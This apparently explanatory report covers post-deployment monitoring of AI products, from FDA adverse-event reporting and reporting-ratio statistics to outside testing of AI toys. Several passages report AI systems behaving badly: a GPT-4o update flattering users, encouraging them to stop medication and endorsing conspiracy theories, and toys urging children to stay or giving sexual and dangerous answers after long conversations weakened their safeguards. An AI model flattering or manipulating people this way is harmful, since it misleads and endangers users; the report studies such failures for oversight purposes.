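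The practical argument for this view is that when a scanner gives a wrong result, the hospital often can't tell whether the AI, the X-ray tube or the operator was at fault. Having one complaints desk for the whole product is easier than asking the hospital to diagnose the fault before it knows where to report it.

The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to change its reporting forms, because they have categories for malfunction, injury and death but no details on risks such as bias or drift. In counts from openFDA, the agency's public data service, none of the 40 most common problem codes between May and September 2026 refers to AI. The most common, with 161,618 entries, is "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which would fit both a tumour missed by an AI and a bad reading from an old test strip. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases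 of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a similar gap in the naming systems that regulators use for devices, so the researchers had to screen many records by hand.

New codes would make reports easier to find but wouldn't produce more of them. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that makers send the FDA a quarterly update whenever they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. They also want makers to check whether similar patients get similar results. These measures would shift some of the burden from doctors, who see one case at a time, to makers, who can compare thousands.

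The industry is right that the existing rules leave room for such checks. But most of these products have no more than a handful of reports, and there would probably be more if complaints were enough to find AI faults. The FDA hasn't settled the matter, and in August 2026 it asked for views on the same question again, this time about devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

### How to find a pattern in a pile of reports

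Analysts who don't know how often people use a product can still compare what people complain about. Suppose the authority has 200 reports on the AI scanner, 30 of which describe a missed tumour. It also has 10,000 reports on other scanners, and 300 of those describe a missed tumour. The proportional reporting ratio is

(30/200) / (300/10,000) = 15% / 3% = 5

The share of complaints that involve missed tumours is therefore five times as high for this scanner as for the others, a pattern called disproportionality. The 95% range for the ratio is about 3.5 to 7.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common rule of thumb flags any ratio of at least 2 that is based on three or more reports and passes a test for chance.

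Small numbers of reports can produce extreme ratios. If a rarely used scanner has only two reports and one describes a missed tumour, the expected number is 3% of 2, or 0.06, so its ratio is nearly 17. Bayesian methods correct for this by pulling ratios based on little evidence towards 1, much as partial pooling pulls one garage door's failure rate towards the fleet's average. A simple version adds 1 to both the actual and the expected number of reports. The rarely used scanner's ratio then falls to 2/1.06, or about 1.9. The first scanner has more reports, so its ratio falls only from 5 to 31/7, or about 4.4.

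The correction can delay detection of a true signal that starts with a few reports. In September 2026 The BMJ published an article alleging that the method for spotting safety signals after Covid vaccination was flawed and that the FDA had ignored this. Gorski (2026) attacked the article in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*. The dispute involved the choice between proportional ratios and Bayesian methods.

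Neither method measures risk. If the AI scanner's maker starts reporting every frozen screen, and this adds 800 reports, the share of reports about missed tumours falls from 15% (30 of 200) to 3% (30 of 1,000). The ratio drops to 1 and the signal disappears, although the software misses as many tumours as before. And if a bad update doubled every kind of fault, each fault's share of the reports would stay the same, and so would the ratio.

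### When the count moves for the wrong reasons

The number of reports equals the number of harms multiplied by the share that people report. An authority sees only the result.

| | Harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year: harm doubles, but doctors tire of reporting | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Third year: harm falls again, but a lawsuit makes the news | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |

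Anyone tracking the number of reports would notice nothing in the second year, when the scanners became more dangerous, and would raise the alarm in the third, when they had improved. The proportional reporting ratio avoids this problem only if people's willingness to report falls equally for all faults. If they stop reporting missed tumours in particular, because they have come to expect them, the ratio falls too.

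A rise in reports can be hard to interpret, as it is with TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received eight reports of problems in the roughly three years TruDi was on sale before its maker added AI in 2021. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the agency has since received at least 100, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

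That is roughly a ninefold increase in reports per year. If surgeons used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would be unchanged. Two patients who had strokes have also sued, and lawsuits can prompt other people to report. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link, and Reuters notes that FDA reports aren't meant to establish causes. The increase is still a good reason to investigate. Investigators could compare the system's logged positions with scans taken after surgery, and count operations with and without the AI.

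Counts can also jump when makers report old events late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* reported that makers had filed more than 1.2 million device reports after the legal deadline, over 400,000 of them more than six months after learning of the event. The medical company BD, which was among those with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of two million service records dating back to 2018, not from delayed complaints. An analyst who sorted BD's reports by filing date would see what looked like a wave of new failures, although they had happened years earlier.

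Knowing how much each product is used would solve part of the problem. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* (2026), a study of devices that treat high blood pressure, explains that MAUDE doesn't include the number of procedures, so nobody can use it to calculate rates or compare products. For *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, researchers obtained yearly sales figures from the maker of a gel used in radiotherapy. With such figures, researchers can at least tell whether a product has more reports because it is worse or because it is more popular. But sales are only a rough measure of how much AI software is used, since one hospital may run it on every scan and another may hardly use it.

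### Pooling reports from the public

Most of these systems depend on makers and hospitals for reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting anyone affected by an AI system report a specific bad experience with it. An organisation would combine the reports on that system over time to work out how it behaves, and certain findings would lead to action.

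Many complaint systems handle individual complaints but have no process for acting on patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond to the customer. Researchers have found troubling patterns in the combined complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from them. In contrast, officials who run VAERS, the US system for reports of health problems after vaccination, look for problems that are reported unusually often and investigate the vaccine when they find one.

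The maker of an AI product, a customer or an outside body can run an incident reporting scheme. The maker knows when it changed the software and can fix faults, but it may ignore or hide the results. An outside body can put pressure on the maker, but it has only the reports to go on and its funding may run out. A customer such as a hospital can tell its doctors what to check and ask the maker to fix faults. One hospital system collected doctors' notes on errors by an AI "scribe", which writes up appointments, and grouped similar notes to find mistakes that could endanger patients.

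Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting scheme for an AI system that is in mainstream use and meets their definition, so the evidence comes mainly from other fields. They acknowledge that people may flood a scheme with false complaints or not know it exists.

### Testing whether one group suffers more

Early in the Covid vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle. Analysis later showed that the increased risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that VAERS could have confirmed this sooner if analysts had compared groups from the start. In related work, some of the same researchers designed a sequential test for this purpose.

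A simplified version uses a running score, like the test for a doubled error rate in home cameras. Suppose young men receive 10% of the doses. If they had the same risk as everyone else and were equally likely to report, they would file about 10% of the reports. In case young men report more readily, the analysts accept any share up to 20%. They start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.5 for each report from a young man and by 0.875 for each report from anyone else, and raise the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true share is 20% or less, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the true share is 30%, the alarm comes after about 110 reports on average.

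Analysts who don't know which group to suspect have to test many. With 50 groups, they can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000. It would then take about 250 reports to trigger the alarm for young men.

The test depends on its assumption about who reports. If young men were four times as likely to report as others, they would file about 31% of the reports even if they faced no extra risk, and the analysts would raise a false alarm. The opposite error is probably more common with household products. Elderly owners of a robot that keeps tripping them may never find the reporting form, so their share of the reports stays small.

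The analysts also need to know each group's share of users. A vaccination programme records people's age and sex, but the maker of a home robot usually doesn't have that information about its users.

### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. Dai and colleagues recount that the model encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI hadn't identified the problem before release. Users posted examples online, and public complaints led the company to restore the earlier version by 29 April, within about a week of the update.

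No formal scheme collected the reports. Dai and colleagues suggest that Twitter pooled them, because likes and reposts showed that many people had the same problem and agreed that it was serious. The fault also suited social media because it affected almost everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots.

Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed severe delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. National magazines and newspapers covered these cases, but OpenAI did not respond as decisively. One reason is that many of the cases had begun before the update, so undoing it couldn't fix the problem. Dai and colleagues also suspect that individual stories on Reddit put less pressure on the company than thousands of similar posts on Twitter.

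A fault in a fleet of devices would often resemble the second case more closely. If an update made a home camera miss people in wheelchairs, few households would notice, and fewer would have an amusing clip to post. OpenAI could also restore the old model for everyone at once because ChatGPT runs on central servers. A camera maker would have to send the old software to cameras in a million homes, and some of those cameras would be offline.

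### Databases built from the news

Several public databases collect reports of incidents involving AI. Anyone can submit cases to the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically collects AI-related news headlines from around the world. Both are useful for finding examples of what can go wrong.

Incident reports are much less useful for monitoring a particular product. Dai and colleagues point out that most entries are news events, that these can involve any AI system, and that many concern how somebody used the system rather than a fault in it. For example, police in New Orleans used facial recognition software despite a ban. An analyst can count such events by type and severity, but the count measures what journalists chose to cover.

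One news article covered an Australian owner whose home cameras labelled kangaroos as people. If 10,000 other households had the same problem, journalists would be unlikely to write 10,000 more articles, and a database built from the news would still contain one incident.

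## How can products that send no data back be monitored?

Outsiders can monitor such products by buying and testing them, examining used ones, and watching people use them. Testing one unit is often enough to prove that a product can fail in a certain way, but such tests don't show how often it fails in people's homes. If the fault is in a model that anyone can download, the model's developer may never hear of it.

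### Data, contact and control

A product can be out of its maker's reach in several ways, and each removes something different.

| Situation | Data from the unit | Contact with the owner | Power to correct the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device never goes online | None, unless somebody reads its memory | Only if the owner registered it | A recall, or an update that the owner installs |
| The owner switches reporting off | None from this unit | Usually remains, through the account or app | Usually remains |
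| The maker has closed | Nobody receives it | The customer list may be lost | Only sellers and authorities can act |
| A company builds a downloaded model into its product | None for the model's developer | Only the product's maker may have it | The developer can publish a better version but can't replace the old copies |

*Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), describes how the company behind Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, shut down suddenly when it lost its funding. After a shutdown like this, a robot that depends on its maker's servers may stop working, which at least ends the risk, but one that computes locally can keep working for years with the same faults.

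AI toys are the best-documented case of outside testing. Most of them send the child's words to a chatbot on a server, so the companies involved could check the conversations. Shops, researchers and authorities can't, so they have to test the toys as if the toys sent no data back.

### What authorities can do with a toy they have bought

Under the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation, national authorities can buy products under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them. Without the cover identity, a maker could recognize the customer and send a specially prepared copy. Authorities can also demand technical documents and, where necessary, access to the software inside. The AI Act applies these rules to AI systems.

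Suppose a talking doll runs a small language model and never goes online. A laboratory could ask it 10,000 questions through a loudspeaker in about 28 hours, at ten seconds each. The laboratory could also open the doll, copy the model and read any log in its memory. It could do all this without the maker's help, even if the maker has closed. If the doll is dangerous, authorities can order a recall. EU law requires a company in the EU to be responsible for certain products, including toys, when the maker is outside the EU.

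### How PIRG tested AI toys

Murray and colleagues bought four toys for $97 to $199 each: Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket unrelated to the chatbot of that name), FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear, and two small robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. They asked about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, both at the start of a conversation and after talking for ten minutes to an hour. They also told each toy that they had to leave. Adults did all the testing, though child development specialists had reviewed the approach.

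In short conversations, all three working toys mostly avoided questions on mature topics. But Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, told the testers where to find matches, and Kumma told them where to find knives, pills and matches. In longer conversations, Kumma explained sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself. When a tester said goodbye, Miko 3 sometimes urged them to stay.

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, at first responded as if to a child but later became sexually explicit. A 15-minute test would have missed both failures because, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, the Bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the Panda's after 30 to 40.

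### How companies responded

A day after the 2025 report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, whose Kumma bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and began a safety audit, but Kumma was back on sale about two weeks after the report (Bacon, 2025, *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?*). In December, PIRG found that Kumma no longer gave the answers about matches and sexual practices (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*).

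OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitors its services for rule violations, but the suspension followed a report by a few people who had tested a teddy bear. Outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring had missed such conversations or nobody had acted on them.

The suspension didn't solve the wider problem. The Defender's *'Not for Kids'* reported that in March 2026 PIRG found 20 toys on sale that used OpenAI's technology, and that FoloToy was still selling its toys. But a toy company's claim to use OpenAI's models is weak evidence that it does. Newsmax's *AI-Powered Toys for Kids Trigger Safety Warnings* (2025) reported that OpenAI says it has no partnership with most of the toy companies that make this claim.

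ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that a year later, Kumma and Miko 3 had improved, but the Alilo Bunny failed for the second year running. Alilo had said after the first tests that it was reviewing the findings.

Shops had more effect on sales. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys that PIRG had flagged. By early December 2026, Amazon had pulled most children's AI toys and required brands to get approval before selling more. On 24 November, New York's governor signed a law that bans sales of AI chatbot toys for five years, starting 90 days after the signing. California will pause sales from January. None of these measures affects toys that children already own.

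### What one toy proves about the others

If a tester gets one toy to explain how to light a match, that shows every copy with the same software and settings can do so too. A single answer on a topic also disproves a claim that the toy never discusses it.

A good answer proves much less than a bad one, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. In WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*, the Alilo Bunny refused to help when a producer asked where the matches were. When a reporter asked a similar question another time, it suggested a kitchen drawer near the stove.

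The number of conversations therefore matters more than the number of toys tested. If a toy fails in one out of 20 conversations, about 60 conversations give testers a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 40 minutes each, those conversations take 40 hours. Testers can use one toy or 60, provided each conversation starts afresh.

Manufacturing faults, by contrast, may affect only some units, so testers may need many copies to find them. If 2% of toys have a battery that overheats, testers need 149 toys for a 95% chance of including a faulty one, which would cost nearly $15,000 at $99 each. PIRG couldn't test Robot MINI properly because it kept losing its internet connection. Testers with a single copy can't tell whether this problem affects the whole product line or just their copy.

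Copies can also stop being identical. Kumma's owner can choose between several models, and the detailed instructions for lighting a match came from a Mistral model, not the default one. The Panda remembers conversations for a month or more, and switching it off and on didn't restore its safeguards. If a teenager has weakened those safeguards, a younger sister may get a toy that behaves differently from a new one.

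Updates make test results outdated. The November 2025 findings about Kumma were no longer accurate a month later. A maker can also correct a toy's answers to published test questions without fixing its other answers, so a second test should include new questions. An offline toy is easier to judge in this respect because, if it doesn't learn, a test result stays valid until its software changes, though any fault also remains until then.

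### Why 27% is not a failure rate

In January 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media published tests of the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. It found 27% of the toys' responses unsuitable for children, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). That percentage covers only answers to the testers' prompts, which differ from the questions children ask at play.

Suppose a test finds that toys give bad answers to 27% of risky questions and to no others. If one in 1,000 questions from real children is risky, about one answer in 3,700 is bad. If one in 20 is risky, about one answer in 74 is bad. The test result is the same in both cases, so estimating how often toys give bad answers in real use also requires knowing what children say to them.

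Britain's product-safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), faced a similar lack of data. Its *Update on OPSS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research* (2024), written by outside consultants, found limited evidence of concrete harm from AI consumer products and called many of the risks theoretical. It also found that market data usually cover "smart" products without separating those that contain AI, so the number of AI units in use is uncertain.

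This is weak evidence of safety. The consultants relied on existing documents and finished their research in September 2024, before the toy tests. If nobody records whether a product contains AI, an injury may never be counted as an AI incident. Still, the toy tests don't contradict the consultants' findings, because they showed that toys can give dangerous answers, not that a child has been harmed by following one.

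### Watching children play

Field studies come closer to normal use. In March 2026 the University of Cambridge published the first study to observe children and their parents with an AI toy sold in shops, Curio's Gabbo, according to an Ars Technica article on SoylentNews. The toy didn't talk about drugs, but it was bad at taking turns in conversation, which a list of test questions about knives would not have revealed. This led to misunderstandings and interrupted the children's play.

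The researchers also didn't see the toy plead with children to stay, as PIRG had seen Miko 3 and another Curio toy do. A field study shows what commonly happens to the families in it, but it is usually too small to catch rare failures. Children may also behave differently with a researcher in the room.

### Used toys and donated logs

Returned and repaired units can show what months of use do to a product. An engineer can check an old toy's memory, software version, battery and microphone, and compare its answers with those of a new one. For offline products, such an inspection may be the only way to read the log. Independent repairers also see products whose makers have gone out of business.

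People mostly return things that have gone wrong, so returned units exaggerate how common faults are, but they can still show the minimum share of units affected. If a maker has sold 100,000 toys and finds 40 overheating batteries among the returns, at least 0.04% of its toys have had the fault. The true share could be much higher, because many owners throw a broken toy away. Buying used toys at random from second-hand sellers would give a more representative sample, though it would miss the toys that nobody resells. With either method, somebody has to protect or delete the previous child's conversations.

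Owners can also donate their logs to researchers. Curio, for example, keeps transcripts for up to 90 days so that parents can read them. If a few hundred families shared theirs, researchers could see what children actually ask, which the 27% figure doesn't include. But volunteers may differ from other families, as in any consent panel.

The transcripts may also be wrong. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers* reports that Common Sense Media tested five more toys in late 2026 and found that their transcripts often left out words or whole sentences. Before relying on donated logs, researchers should record some conversations with a separate microphone and compare them with the transcripts.

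### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because its bear relied on OpenAI's servers. If a toy maker downloads a model and runs it on its own server or inside the toy, the model's developer can't switch it off or see the conversations. According to a study that Rao and colleagues cite, developers don't know how others use their models unless the companies that deploy them collect this information and share it.

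Anyone can test a downloadable model directly, which is much faster than talking to a toy that runs it. The results may not carry over to the toy, because its maker may have retrained the model, compressed it to fit a small chip, or added filters. Testers therefore still have to buy and test the finished toy, then tell the developer what they found.

That last step often fails. Rao and colleagues describe experts who don't know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to security flaws, and cite research that found no central body to receive such reports. Registers, version labels and contact points could each help.

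A contact point is a published address where the developer accepts reports of harm. It costs little and is probably the best place to start. If a laboratory finds that one toy stops responding as it should to a child, the developer can check whether the model is to blame and publish a warning for everyone who uses the model. But a small team that gives its model away may not have the staff to read the reports.

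A version label would identify the model in a product. Murray and colleagues couldn't establish exactly which models Curio's and Miko's toys used, and an accurate label would have helped them. A laboratory could check a label with a hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if the file changes even slightly. Because retraining or compressing a model changes its hash, the label would also have to identify the original model.

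A register would list the products built on each model. If a model proved faulty, its developer could write to the makers of all the listed products instead of hoping that they read its website. A voluntary register would probably miss the least careful makers. PIRG found Google's models in toys although Google's terms prohibit their use in products for under-18s, and a company that ignores such terms is unlikely to register. Marketplaces have more power to obtain this information, since Amazon, for example, could ask for the model's name and version before approving a toy.

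Even with a complete register, the developer only knows which makers to warn. Each maker then has to correct its own toys, and if a toy is offline or its maker has closed, the shop may have the only record of who bought it. In November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to notify people who had already bought AI toys. After a recall, EU law requires marketplaces to notify the buyers they can identify, which leaves out families who bought the toy at a flea market.
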